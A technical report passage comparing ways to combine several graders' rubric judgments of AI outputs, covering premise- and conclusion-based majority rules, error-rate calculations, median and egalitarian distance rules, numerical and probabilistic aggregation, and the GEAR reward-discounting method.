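A premise-based panel can pass an output that every grader failed. Suppose a rubric requires an answer to be accurate, safe and complete, and each of three graders fails it on a different criterion. Each criterion still passes by two votes to one, so the panel passes the answer although all three graders consider it unacceptable (own example). Under the conclusion-based rule, more than half of the graders on an odd-sized panel always agree with its verdict.

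That verdict also rests on complete readings of the output, because each grader's own verdict follows from one reading, even if that reading is mistaken. Combining answers from different graders can lose this consistency. One grader may call a bold medical claim accurate because it interprets a later warning as qualifying the claim, while another overlooks the warning and marks the answer unsafe. Using the first grader's answer on accuracy with the second's answer on safety would join two incompatible readings.

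Voting on verdicts also works when graders don't share the same criteria. The panel can include a reward model that returns only a score, once the developer sets a passing score. It can also include a grader that uses a different rubric, provided that its verdict means the same thing as the others'. The premise-based rule can't use either one unless it also judges the shared criteria.

Some benchmarks follow the same order with numerical scores. In *DLawBench*, each judge decides whether a legal consultation meets many small requirements, such as asking about a particular fact. The benchmark calculates a rate from each judge's decisions, then takes the median across judges, which is the counterpart of majority voting for continuous scores. Each rate therefore comes from a single judge's decisions rather than from majority votes on the requirements.

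Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026) define this order formally in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*. For a fixed task and response, each evaluator answers yes (1) or no (0) on each of N components, giving V₁, …, V_N. A rule G, chosen before anyone sees the answers, turns them into one vote, Y = G(V₁, …, V_N). In the strict version, Y is the product V₁ × … × V_N, so a single 0 makes that evaluator's vote 0. The panel accepts the response if the share of evaluators with Y = 1 reaches a threshold, such as one half.

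Lago and colleagues stress that taking majorities on the components first and then applying G is generally a different procedure, which they don't analyze. Applying G to each evaluator's sheet first, as they do, has a technical advantage because the theory then deals only with the single yes/no vote that each sheet produces. The answers on a sheet may depend on each other in any way, and the panel can still be studied as a sequence of yes/no votes, however complicated the rubric is.

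They aim for reproducibility, meaning that a small panel should reach the same decision as the whole population of evaluators it is drawn from. The main quantity is "clarity", the distance between the population's share of yes votes and the threshold. If 90% of evaluators would accept a response and the threshold is 50%, its clarity is 0.4 and a small panel will nearly always accept it too. If 52% would accept it, even a fairly large panel may accept or reject it.

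In a pilot study, Lago and colleagues collected 40 verdicts from language models on each of 50 hand-picked cases. For 47 of the cases, a random panel of seven drawn from the 40 verdicts had at most a 1% chance of disagreeing with the decision of the full set. But each prompt asked for one overall verdict, so there were no judgments on separate criteria for G to combine, and the study doesn't compare voting on the criteria with voting on the verdicts. Agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts were right. The researchers had built 13 cases to have no determinate answer, and according to their statistical check, large panels would still decide nine of these consistently.

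The conclusion-based rule gives the panel no collective answer on the criteria. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) considers this perhaps sufficient in law but unacceptable as a general solution. It matters little for a benchmark that reports only a pass rate, but a training method that rewards each criterion separately can't use the rule.

### How often each rule is right

The two rules also differ in how often they reach the correct verdict, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose an output is acceptable only if it meets five criteria, and three graders each judge each criterion correctly with probability p = 0.9, independently across graders and criteria. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) likewise measures a judge's competence as the probability of deciding each premise correctly. The figures below are this report's calculations unless the text names a source.

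If each of three independent graders gives a certain answer with probability x, at least two of them give it with probability

T(x) = 3x²(1 − x) + x³ = x²(3 − 2x).

A majority is therefore right on any one criterion with probability T(0.9) = 0.972. The premise-based rule passes a truly good output if the majority is right on all five criteria, which has probability

T(0.9)⁵ = 0.972⁵ ≈ 0.87.

Under the conclusion-based rule, a grader passes the good output only if it makes no mistake on any criterion, which has probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The panel passes it if at least two graders do, with probability

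T(0.9⁵) = T(0.59) ≈ 0.63.

Now take an output that fails exactly one criterion. The premise-based rule passes it if the majority misses the fault and is right on the other four criteria. The conclusion-based rule passes it if at least two graders each miss the fault and make no other mistake. The probabilities are

(1 − 0.972) × 0.972⁴ ≈ 0.025 and T(0.1 × 0.9⁴) = T(0.066) ≈ 0.012.

The difference is large for good outputs because the premise-based rule corrects mistakes one criterion at a time. If one grader wrongly marks a good output as inaccurate and another wrongly marks it as unsafe, the rest of the panel outvotes each of them on that criterion, and the output passes. Under the conclusion-based rule, both graders vote to fail the output, and it fails.

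The table adds the results for one grader working alone and for two other voting thresholds.

| Rule | Good output passes | Output with one fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 59.0% | 6.6% |
| Three graders, majority on each criterion | 86.8% | 2.5% |
| Three graders, majority on the verdict | 63.4% | 1.2% |
| Three graders, one favourable verdict is enough | 93.1% | 18.4% |
| Three graders, all verdicts must be favourable | 20.6% | 0.03% |

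Compared with a single grader, the conclusion-based panel mainly reduces wrong passes and does little to improve the grading of good outputs. The last line shows the veto rule, which gives the same result whether the panel votes on the criteria or on the verdict.

The choice between the two majority rules depends on how much worse one error is than the other and on how common good outputs are. Compared with the premise-based rule, the conclusion-based rule wrongly rejects about 233 more of every 1,000 good outputs and wrongly passes about 13 fewer of every 1,000 outputs with one fault. If both kinds of output are equally common, the conclusion-based rule is better only when a wrong pass is more than about 18 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If nine in ten outputs have a fault, the threshold falls to about twice as bad. A wrong pass may well be more than 18 times as bad for a filter that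 blocks dangerous instructions. For a benchmark where both errors distort the ranking equally, the premise-based rule is better unless good outputs are very rare. In training, good outputs may be rare at first and common later, so the better rule could change during a single run.

The premise-based rule is more lenient than a majority vote on verdicts, but it is also better at separating good outputs from faulty ones when a developer wants to pass most good outputs. It passes 87% of good outputs and 2.5% of outputs with one fault. Voting on verdicts can also pass 87% of good outputs if the developer switches at random between requiring two favourable verdicts and requiring one, but this would wrongly pass about 15% of outputs with one fault. Voting on verdicts does better when the developer wants to pass very few faulty outputs. A majority vote on verdicts passes 63% of good outputs and 1.2%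 of faulty ones. Switching at random between a majority on each criterion and unanimity can match that 1.2%, but then only 53% of good outputs pass.

Bovens and Rabinowicz reached a similar conclusion for verdicts that depend on two criteria. They found that the premise-based rule is right more often in most situations. The conclusion-based rule does better when voters are few or not very competent, or when few candidates are good. With three voters and each criterion true half the time, the conclusion-based rule is more accurate if each voter's chance of judging a criterion correctly is below about 71%. At 60%, it reaches the right verdict 73.4% of the time, against 71.0% for the premise-based rule.

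The conclusion-based rule can do better in these cases because a grader's two mistakes may cancel out. Suppose an accurate output is unsafe. One grader sees the danger, another misses it but wrongly finds a factual error, and the third finds nothing wrong. Two graders fail the output, so the conclusion-based rule correctly blocks it. The premise-based rule passes it, because two graders consider it accurate and two consider it safe.

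However, the second grader was right by accident, and Bovens and Rabinowicz show that this matters if the panel should also be right about the reasons. If a majority of graders each judge every criterion correctly, the majority on each criterion is also correct, but the converse doesn't hold. The premise-based rule is therefore always at least as likely as the conclusion-based rule to be right for the right reasons. In the example with five criteria, the premise-based rule judges all five correctly 87% of the time, while at least two graders each judge all five correctly only 63% of the time. The conclusion-based panel blocks almost 99% of outputs with one fault, but often without a majority that has correctly identified that fault and no others. This is a serious weakness if someone uses the graders' explanations to repair the output.

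Larger panels help the premise-based rule much more than the conclusion-based rule. With nine graders, the premise-based rule passes 99.6% of good outputs and 0.09% of those with one fault, while the conclusion-based rule passes 71% and 0.01%. Only 59% of graders would pass a good output, so its clarity, as Lago and colleagues use the term, is 0.09 on the verdict, compared with 0.4 on each criterion. Passing 95% of good outputs takes five graders under the premise-based rule and roughly 80 under the conclusion-based rule. With seven criteria, a single grader would pass a good output only 48% of the time. Because that is below half, adding graders would make the conclusion-based rule less likely to pass good outputs.

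Real panels won't gain this much, because graders share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found almost no benefit beyond five judges. A panel can even do worse than its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median of three language models that each graded a whole rubric at once. On every collection tested, this median was less accurate than the best individual judge in the comparison, by up to 14.7 percentage points, though only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance. Either rule can also give graders an incentive to misreport their answers.

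### When the basic criteria are not basic

The premise-based rule needs a set of criteria that settles the verdict in every case. Endriss and colleagues explicitly require this for a complete collective sheet. A rubric that makes accuracy and safety necessary but not sufficient doesn't meet this condition, so the panel has no verdict on an output it finds accurate and safe. The panel could vote on the verdict in such cases, which would bring back part of the conclusion-based rule.

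The premise-based rule has a further problem when the basic criteria constrain each other. Suppose a rubric labels every response as a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal, and passes either kind of answer to a harmless question. If three graders choose three different labels, each label loses two to one, and the response again has none. A program that still applies the definition of a pass finds neither a full nor a partial answer and fails the response, although two of the three graders would pass it (own example). The rule guarantees only that the verdict follows from the majority answers, which in this case are already inconsistent with the rubric.

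Using another method to vote on the criteria doesn't always help. Mongin presents a theorem he proved with Dietrich about rules that decide each basic criterion from the votes on that criterion alone. The theorem also requires that no single grader always determine the answers to all the basic criteria, and that the panel adopt any answer all graders give, including on the verdict. No such rule meets both requirements if chains of conditional entailment connect all the basic criteria and the mild condition about reversing two answers also holds among them. Mongin notes that the impossibility disappears if the panel may overrule a unanimous verdict.

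When the graders take the definition of "acceptable" as given, no such chain links accuracy to safety, so the theorem doesn't rule out a solution. Majority voting works when there are two criteria. If more than half of the panel accepts each criterion, at least one grader accepts both, so the panel can't pass an output that every grader fails. With three or more criteria, the panel can pass such an output, as the answer with three different faults showed. A panel can prevent this with m criteria by requiring more than (m − 1)/m of the graders to accept each criterion and otherwise answering no (own derivation). For three graders and five criteria, that means unanimity, which passes only 21% of good outputs in the model above.

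Letting the panel overrule its graders is sometimes correct. In the same model, the premise-based majority passes about 2.3% of good outputs even though all three graders fail them, because each grader makes a different mistake (own calculation). The unanimous verdict is less trustworthy than the panel's when the graders' faults are independent slips, but a pass that no grader supports is much harder to justify when those faults reflect different but reasonable readings of the output.

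Even when the criteria don't constrain each other, the rubric's author can change the result by dividing them more or less finely, without changing any grader's opinion or the meaning of the verdict. Suppose an output must be grounded and safe to pass, and "grounded" means that it cites a source and that the source supports its claim. All three graders find the output safe. The first also finds it grounded. The second thinks it cites a source that doesn't support the claim, and the third thinks the source would support the claim but isn't properly cited. If the panel votes on "grounded" and "safe", the output fails because only one grader finds it grounded. If the panel votes on "cites a source", "source supports the claim" and "safe", the output passes because every criterion has a majority (own example).

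*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* points out that some problems can't be divided into premises and conclusions. Suppose three graders answer three questions about a response: whether it says that a drug is safe for children, whether the reference document says so, and whether the two agree. Any two answers determine the third. The first grader answers yes to all three questions, the second answers yes only to the first question, and the third answers yes only to the second question. If the panel votes on the first two questions, it concludes that both texts call the drug safe and therefore agree. If it votes on the first and third, it concludes that only the response calls the drug safe. If it votes on the second and third, it concludes that only the document does (own example). Each choice of premises gives the same answers as a different grader, and the rubric's logic doesn't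 favour any of the choices.

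## Choosing the consistent grade sheet closest to the panel

A panel can choose a whole grade sheet at once instead of voting on parts of it. The median rule compares every consistent sheet with the sheets the graders submitted and returns the consistent sheet with the fewest total disagreements. The result always satisfies the rubric's constraints, and nobody has to decide which criteria are the premises.

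Let x₁, …, xₙ be the graders' sheets, let C be the set of consistent sheets, and let d(x, y) be the number of criteria, including the verdict, on which two sheets differ (the Hamming distance). The rule returns the sheet x in C that minimizes

d(x, x₁) + d(x, x₂) + … + d(x, xₙ).

If the majority sheet is consistent, the median rule returns it, because each majority answer disagrees with the fewest graders on its criterion. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) lists several other names for the rule, including "prototype" and "distance-based procedure". Applied to rankings, the median rule is the Kemeny rule.

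The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies it to the three judges in the contract case, whose answers match those of the three graders of the cleaning product.

| Candidate (a, s, v) | Distance to grader 1 (1,1,1) | Distance to grader 2 (1,0,0) | Distance to grader 3 (0,1,0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1,0,0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
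| (0,1,0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (0,0,0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (1,1,0), inconsistent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The majority sheet (1,1,0) is closest to the panel, but the rubric excludes it, and the three next-closest sheets tie. The output passes on one of these and fails on the other two. Under this rubric, three graders produce an inconsistent majority sheet only when they submit these three sheets, one each. The median rule therefore produces a tie whenever a panel of three would need it (own calculation).

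Computer scientists also arrived at the median rule while studying how to combine databases and sensor readings. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, by Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, describes belief merging as working out a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs and a set of integrity constraints that the result must respect. For a panel of graders, the integrity constraints are the rubric's logical constraints. A distance-based method measures how far each permitted result is from each member's beliefs, then combines those distances. Adding the distances and choosing the result with the smallest total gives the median rule.

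Belief merging doesn't require each grader's answers to be consistent or complete, as judgment aggregation usually does. A grader that marks an output accurate, unsafe and acceptable has broken the rubric, so the panel can't adopt its sheet, but its three answers still count towards the distances. If a grader leaves answers blank, the method measures the distance to the nearest way of filling them in. For example, a grader that answers only that the output is safe is at distance 0 from (1,1,1) and (0,1,0) and distance 1 from (1,0,0).

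Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, combined this method with language models to summarise film reviews, not to grade. One model extracts each critic's opinion on seven aspects of a film, such as plot and pacing. The merging step finds the set of opinions closest to those of all the critics, and a model then writes it up as a summary. Some strong models, such as GPT-5, reconciled the reviews reasonably well on their own, but others did much worse. Merging the opinions first made the results more even across models.

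### How much the verdict should count

The calculation above gives a disagreement about the verdict the same weight as a disagreement about accuracy. If a disagreement about the verdict instead counts w times as much, the total for (1,1,1) becomes 2 + 2w, the totals for (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) become 3 + w, and the total for (0,0,0) becomes 4 + w. The output then passes if w is below 1 and fails if w is above 1, although the rule still doesn't determine whether a failing output is inaccurate or unsafe (own calculation).

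A similar comparison works for any odd panel and any verdict that requires all of several criteria. Suppose every criterion has a majority in favour but the verdict has a majority against. To pass the output, the panel must overturn the majority on the verdict, which costs w times its margin. To fail the output, it must overturn at least one majority on a criterion, and the cheapest is the one with the smallest margin. The output passes if

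w × (margin against the verdict) < (smallest margin in favour of a criterion).

With equal weights, the median rule can either pass or fail an output when most graders approve each criterion but most overall verdicts are to fail. Suppose three of seven graders find an output accurate and safe, two find it only accurate and two find it only safe. Graders approve each criterion by five votes to two but reject the output overall by four to three, and the median rule passes it. If only one grader finds it accurate and safe, while three find it only accurate and three only safe, they approve each criterion by four to three but reject the output by six to one, and the median rule fails it (own example). Seven is the smallest odd number of graders for which the equal-weight rule can pass an output despite a majority of failing verdicts on this rubric. With five graders, such a split leads to either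 a tie or a fail (own calculation).

Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, describe the premise-based and conclusion-based rules as the two extremes of this weighting. A verdict weight w close to zero gives the premise-based rule. A very large w gives the conclusion-based rule, but also supplies the criterion answers closest to the panel's that fit the verdict. The median rule leaves the choice between the two sides to whoever sets w, but it allows intermediate positions and takes the size of each majority into account.

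The most awkward result of the premise-based rule is that it can pass an output that every grader failed. The median rule never does this if a verdict requires m criteria and the verdict's weight is more than 1 − 2/m times the weight of each criterion. Equal weights always meet this condition (own derivation).

For small panels, the equal-weight rule differs little from either the conclusion-based or the premise-based rule, depending on how ties are counted. In the earlier model with three graders, five criteria and 90% accuracy on each criterion, it passes 63% of good outputs, ties on 21% and fails 16%. If ties count as fails, it gives exactly the same verdicts as the conclusion-based rule. If ties count as passes, it passes 84.5% of good outputs and 2.3% of outputs with one fault, close to the premise-based rule's 86.8% and 2.5% (own calculation).

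### When the closest sheet is the most likely truth

Minimizing total disagreement with the panel finds a compromise and, under the right assumptions, also the most probable answer. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains that the Kemeny rule does both for rankings. It returns the closest consensus, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable. Whether the same holds for grade sheets depends on how graders make mistakes.

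Suppose the true sheet is consistent and each grader gets each answer wrong with the same probability ε, below one half, independently of every other answer. The verdict is one of these answers, so the grader judges it separately. If a candidate sheet disagrees with D of the N answers submitted by the panel, the probability of those answers, assuming the candidate is true, is

ε^D × (1 − ε)^(N − D).

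This falls as D rises, so the closest consistent sheet is also the most likely one. If accuracy differs between criteria, each answer should be weighted by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. If accuracy is 90% on the criteria and 80% on the verdict, the verdict has about 0.63 times the weight of a criterion, and the cleaning product passes. If accuracy on the verdict is 95%, the ratio is about 1.34, and the product fails (own derivation).

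Graders that erred in this way would often submit inconsistent sheets, but a grader that follows the rubric never does. Such a grader may have derived its verdict from its answers on accuracy and safety. If so, the verdict adds no evidence and its correct weight is zero, and the most likely sheet is the one the premise-based rule returns.

In a third case, the grader answers every question separately, but the developer discards inconsistent sheets and reruns the grader until it returns a consistent one. This changes the probabilities because some true sheets have more consistent neighbours than others, so there are more wrong sheets the grader can return. The median sheet may then no longer be the single most likely one. Rankings don't have this problem because every ranking has the same number of others at each distance.

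The table shows how much the assumption matters for the three sheets about the cleaning product. It assumes that a grader misjudges each answer 10% of the time and that all four consistent sheets were equally likely beforehand (own calculation).

| How graders produce their sheets | Probability that the output is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Judge accuracy and safety, then derive the verdict | 81% |
| Judge all three separately, repeating until consistent | 39% |
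| Judge all three separately, with inconsistent sheets allowed | 32% |

In the second row, the passing sheet (1,1,1) is the most likely single sheet, but the output is probably unacceptable because the three failing sheets are more likely in total. A developer who needs only the verdict should add up the probabilities of all the sheets that give each verdict.

The choice of weight therefore depends partly on how the graders produce their verdicts. If a language model forms an overall impression and then fills in the criteria to match, its verdict may carry more information than the rubric's logic suggests. If software computes the verdict from the model's answers, as in GSR, the verdict adds no information beyond those answers.

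### Protecting the grader furthest from the result

Minimizing the total distance can leave one grader far from the chosen sheet. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies two egalitarian rules, which instead depend on how the disagreement is distributed among the graders. MaxHam chooses the consistent sheet whose greatest distance from any grader is smallest. MaxEq chooses the consistent sheet with the smallest difference between its distances from the furthest and nearest graders.

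These aims conflict. In one example, two people's sheets differ on four of six issues. One permitted result is at distance 1 from the first person's sheet and 3 from the second's, while another is at distance 4 from both. MaxHam selects the first result because its largest distance is 3 rather than 4. MaxEq selects the second result because it is equally far from both sheets, although it is further from each of them than the first result is.

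Neither egalitarian rule follows the majority. Suppose 99 graders submit (1,1,1) and one submits (0,0,0) (own example). The median rule returns (1,1,1). Both egalitarian rules return a tie between (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), so the output fails because of one grader, and it would still fail if a thousand more graders accepted it. This result could be reasonable if each grader represented a group of people whose values the panel had to respect, and Botan and colleagues mention moral choices as an application. It is hard to defend when the graders are trying to answer a factual question and one of them may be broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that judgment aggregation should aim more at reaching the right decision than at distributing dissatisfaction fairly.

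Squaring the distances before adding them gives a majority less control over the result. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) proposes this for rankings because, under the ordinary Kemeny rule, a criterion with 51% of the weight completely determines the result, when it should have only 51% of the influence. Similarly, the ordinary rule for grade sheets returns any sheet submitted by more than half of the panel. If three of five graders submit (1,1,1) and two submit (0,0,0), squaring changes the result to a tie between (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), both of which fail an output that most graders passed (own calculation). Proportional influence makes sense for a product ranking in which price and quality should both count, but it is less suitable when graders disagree about a fact, because a result between their sheets may be one that nobody believes.

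None of these alternatives selects a single grade sheet in the cleaning product example. MaxHam and squared distances leave the same three sheets tied, and MaxEq leaves all four tied (own calculation).

### From yes/no answers to scores

Numerical judgment aggregation extends the theory to graders that return scores, as many do. Dietrich and List give the most general results. Their "median rule" differs from this section's method because it takes the median score on each issue separately, which is the same as majority voting for yes/no criteria. They call choosing a whole consistent sheet a "distance-based rule".

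Their first theorem concerns any problem with a minimal inconsistent set of more than two answers, whether the answers are yes/no or numerical. It shows that no aggregation rule can meet List and Pettit's conditions of universal domain, collective rationality and anonymity together with three others:

- If the panel is split between just two sheets, the rule favours neither sheet for its content.
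- The result on each issue depends only on the graders' answers on that issue.
- If a grader switches to the sheet the panel has already chosen, the result stays the same.

Each of the two median rules gives up one condition. The issue-by-issue median can return an inconsistent sheet, and the distance-based rule lets answers on one issue affect the result on another. Averaging can also return an inconsistent sheet, and its result can change when a grader switches to that result. For example, if half the panel gives 10 and half gives 20, the average is 15, but it rises when someone who gave 10 switches to 15.

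The second theorem explains why the last two conditions matter. Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if someone can move the result on an issue towards their own view by misreporting their views. Suppose three graders give scores of 2, 3 and 4, so that the average is 3. The third grader can raise the average to 3.33 by reporting 5, but the median stays at 3 (own example). Dietrich and List prove that any non-manipulable rule that accepts every combination of consistent sheets must meet both conditions. The third theorem, which follows directly, is that no non-manipulable rule can meet the other four conditions when the constraints tie three or more issues together. The distance-based rule is therefore manipulable, and a grader may be able to change the panel's answer on accuracy by changing its own answer on safety.

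Their last two theorems concern whether the issue-by-issue median gives the true scores. A grader counts as competent on an issue if its chance of not scoring too low and its chance of not scoring too high are each above one half. A competent grader can still be wrong most of the time. For example, a grader that gives the true score 30% of the time and errs equally often in each direction is competent. If such graders err independently, the median of three is exactly right 44% of the time, and the median of nine 66% of the time (own calculation). The fourth theorem shows that this accuracy keeps rising towards certainty as graders are added, if they are independent, equally reliable and always competent.

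The fifth theorem replaces these assumptions with more realistic ones, allowing for shared influences such as misleading evidence that affects everyone. It requires only that graders be competent more often than they are incompetent to the same degree. Larger panels still do at least as well as smaller ones, but there is a limit to their accuracy. Suppose each grader has an 80% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly on nine outputs in ten, but only a 20% chance on the tenth, which contains something misleading. A single grader is right 74% of the time and a panel of three is right 82% of the time, but no panel can exceed 90%, however large it is (own example).

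Dietrich and List conclude that the issue-by-issue median performs reasonably well. It resists manipulation, ignores extreme scores and needs only an ordering of the possible scores, whereas averaging also requires the distances between scores to be meaningful. Citing work by Kilinc, they note that another quantile may be more accurate if graders tend to score too high or too low. The median's main weakness is inconsistency. The distance-based rule avoids this but gives up protection against manipulation, so their favourable conclusion doesn't extend to it.

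They suggest two ways to keep the issue-by-issue median consistent. The first is to use it only when the same grader is in the middle on every issue, as happens when graders differ only in severity. The second is a premise-based rule for numbers, which takes medians only of the basic quantities and calculates the rest from them. The result then depends on which quantities count as basic, which may be unclear in a complex system such as the climate.

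Dietrich and List's discussion of non-human groups is mainly about animals choosing a direction of travel, a grazing spot or a nest site. Animals can "vote" by moving, without any formal procedure, and Dietrich and List leave open whether they ever vote strategically. They think finding the truth matters greatly for such groups and consistency matters less, because animals seldom decide several connected issues together. A panel applying a rubric does decide connected issues together, so it faces the full consistency problem.

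Graders can also report a range instead of one score. In *Numerical Judgment Aggregation* (Smits, 2025), each participant gives an interval for each quantity, and the constraints are equations or inequalities. The paper's median rule takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. If three graders report 1–2, 3–5 and exactly 4, the result is 3–4 (own example). Smits also defines repair operations that turn an output in an unwanted format into an interval or a single number, but these repairs don't by themselves make the numbers satisfy the constraints.

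A single score needs no special treatment. Nehring and Pivato represent it as a series of yes/no questions about whether the output deserves at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on. Answers to these questions constrain each other only in pairs, so majority voting on each question produces consistent answers, and the median rule returns the median score whatever the weights.

Choosing the closest sheet is harder when several scores are connected, and the result depends on how distance is measured. In the earlier example, three graders gave two criteria the scores (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), with the total as a third score. If the rule adds up absolute differences, every pair of non-negative scores with a sum of at most 1 is equally close to the panel. If it adds up squared differences, the only closest pair is the average, (1/3, 1/3), with a total of 2/3 (own calculation).

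### Ties, overruled majorities and duplicated criteria

The rule often returns several tied sheets, which leaves the choice among them open. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) therefore defines the result as a set of sheets. Aghaebe and colleagues average the tied results, but for the cleaning product this gives 2/3 for accuracy, 2/3 for safety and 1/3 for the verdict, which are just the panel's vote shares (own calculation). Limiting the choice to sheets that a grader submitted doesn't break the tie either, because graders submitted all three of the tied sheets here.

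Ties become less common as the margins vary more, but sometimes a tie is the right result. The three graders who compared a response about a drug with its reference document submitted the same three sheets, and under that rubric each sheet again has a total distance of 4. The votes and the logic are symmetrical, so any rule that picked a winner would favour a criterion or a grader. A benchmark can report such a case as undecided, but a training run can't, so the developer should choose a tie-breaking rule in advance. With small panels, that choice may determine many of the results.

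The median rule can also overrule a majority. Suppose four of seven graders find an output accurate and five find it safe, but only two find it both. The rule returns (0,1,0), which marks the output safe but inaccurate. If the same four graders had all found it safe too, the rule would have marked it accurate, even though the votes on accuracy were the same (own example).

Every consistent result would overturn some majority here. Passing the output would overturn a five-to-two majority against passing it, and marking it unsafe would overturn a five-to-two majority for safety. The median rule overturns only the four-to-three majority for accuracy. *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2019) defends the underlying principle, supermajority efficiency, which holds that larger majorities should take precedence over smaller ones when they conflict.

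This principle alone doesn't single out the median rule, since other rules also respect it, including some that give a near-unanimous majority more weight than its share of votes. In their 2018 paper, Nehring and Pivato show that when issues are equally weighted and the possible sheets are sufficiently varied, the median rule is the only one that applies supermajority efficiency across collections of decisions, responds continuously to changes in the panel, and satisfies reinforcement. Reinforcement means that if two panels separately choose the same sheet, they also choose it when combined. The small rubric is varied enough for this theorem (own check).

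Reinforcement is easier to accept for a compromise than for an estimate of the truth, as Nehring and Pivato acknowledge. If one panel is unanimous on a criterion and another is almost evenly split, the combined panel has a clear but far from unanimous majority. That is different evidence from what either panel provides alone, so an impartial observer could reasonably reach a different conclusion. For estimation, Nehring and Pivato offer another condition, that a given change of opinion in one part of the panel should always count in the same way. AI graders are usually used to estimate something, so the argument for the median rule is weaker for them unless their errors also fit the model under which the rule's output is the most likely truth.

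The weights are open to a similar complaint, since Nehring and Pivato themselves call equal weights for premises and conclusions "quite arbitrary". They suggest having a separate body or a standing policy set the weights in advance, which at least stops anyone from choosing them to suit a particular case. A developer with human labels can do better by estimating how accurate the graders are on each criterion and whether their verdicts add information beyond their criterion answers. Those estimates apply only to outputs like the labelled ones.

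Weights can also change unintentionally, because asking the same question twice has the same effect as doubling its weight. The cleaning product fails if the rubric has a second verdict that means the same as "acceptable", such as "fit to release", but passes if the rubric instead has a second wording of both accuracy and safety (own calculation). Rubrics written by language models may well contain such near-duplicates. A rubric author who notices them can merge them or divide one weight among them.

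The verdict partly duplicates the other answers, because it follows from them. Duddy and Piggins, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, note that two people who agree on safety can disagree about the verdict only if they disagree about accuracy, yet the Hamming distance counts two disagreements. They propose counting the fewest logically coherent changes that turn one sheet into the other, so that changing accuracy and the verdict together counts once. For the cleaning product, this breaks the tie. The total distance is 2 for (1,1,1), 3 for each of (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and 4 for (0,0,0), so the output passes. However, when a verdict requires all of several independent criteria, the new distance counts only disagreements on those criteria, so the verdict has no weight and the panel can again pass an output that every grader failed (own calculation).

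## Combining scores as probabilities

A yes/no answer doesn't show how confident the grader was. A grader that gives an output a 55% chance of being safe and one that gives it 99% both answer yes. Some researchers therefore treat grades as uncertain measurements. They keep the probabilities, apply the rubric's logic to them, and round to pass or fail only at the end.

In the cleaning product example, rounding too early can lose information that changes the result (own example). Suppose each grader gives 95% wherever it answered yes. If the two objections are mild, at 45%, the panel's average is 78% for accuracy and 78% for safety. Treating the criteria as independent, the probability that the output meets both is about 61%, so it passes. If the objections are firm, at 5%, both averages fall to 65% and the probability of meeting both falls to 42%, so the output fails. Rounding each grader's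 probabilities to yes or no first would produce the same three grade sheets in both cases.

The order of merging still matters, though less than before. If each grader multiplies its own two probabilities and the panel then averages the products, the results are 59% and 33% instead of 61% and 42%, but both verdicts stay the same. Rounding can also bring the paradox back. With firm objections, the panel's probabilities are 65% for accurate, 65% for safe and 42% for acceptable. These figures are compatible, but rounding all three gives "accurate, safe and not acceptable", which the rubric excludes. A panel that combines scores as probabilities should therefore round only the verdict, or report the probabilities unrounded.

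### Credit that depends on another criterion

GEAR, Lv and colleagues' method for discounting credit by degrees, applies this approach to training rewards. It aims to remove "false credit propagation", in which a criterion changes the reward even though the condition that makes it relevant is not met. This can happen even if the grader judges every criterion correctly, because a weighted sum still gives credit for evidence when the response fails on factual grounding.

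GEAR treats each criterion as a binary event and the grader's score pᵢ as an estimate of its probability. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and the rubric, but no responses, and links the criteria in a graph. It first sorts them into core requirements, extras, penalties and conditions of applicability, which rules out implausible links, such as an extra being a prerequisite for a core requirement. It then gives each remaining link a type. The examples below come from the instructions for medical rubrics.

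| Type of link | First criterion | Dependent criterion | Share of credit kept if the first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 60% |
| Strong prerequisite | Explains that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 20% |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Wrongly recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy | 0% |

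Software removes invalid links and breaks any loops, so that GEAR can always process a criterion after the ones it depends on. The adjusted probability of criterion i is

qᵢ = pᵢ × ∏ⱼ [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ],

where j runs over the criteria that i depends on and λⱼᵢ is the share in the last column. With probability qⱼ the condition holds and the dependent criterion keeps its full score; otherwise it keeps only the share λⱼᵢ. A link can therefore suppress a score but never raise it. The reward is Σwᵢqᵢ divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is the usual weighted sum with q in place of p. If every λ is 1, GEAR reduces to that sum. If every λ is 0 and the conditions are rounded to yes or no, it becomes a hard gate, which cancels dependent credit completely.

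Suppose someone with leg cramps asks whether a potassium level of 3.9 is the cause, and the rubric gives equal weight to the two potassium criteria in the table (own example). Response A wrongly calls the level low but concludes that something else is causing the cramps. Response B explains that the level is normal but never says whether potassium is causing the cramps.

| | Score for "level is normal" | Score for the conclusion | Weighted sum | GEAR |
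|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Response B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weighted sum gives A the full 0.9 for a conclusion that contradicts A's own reading of the test. GEAR reduces that credit to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25, and barely changes B's score.

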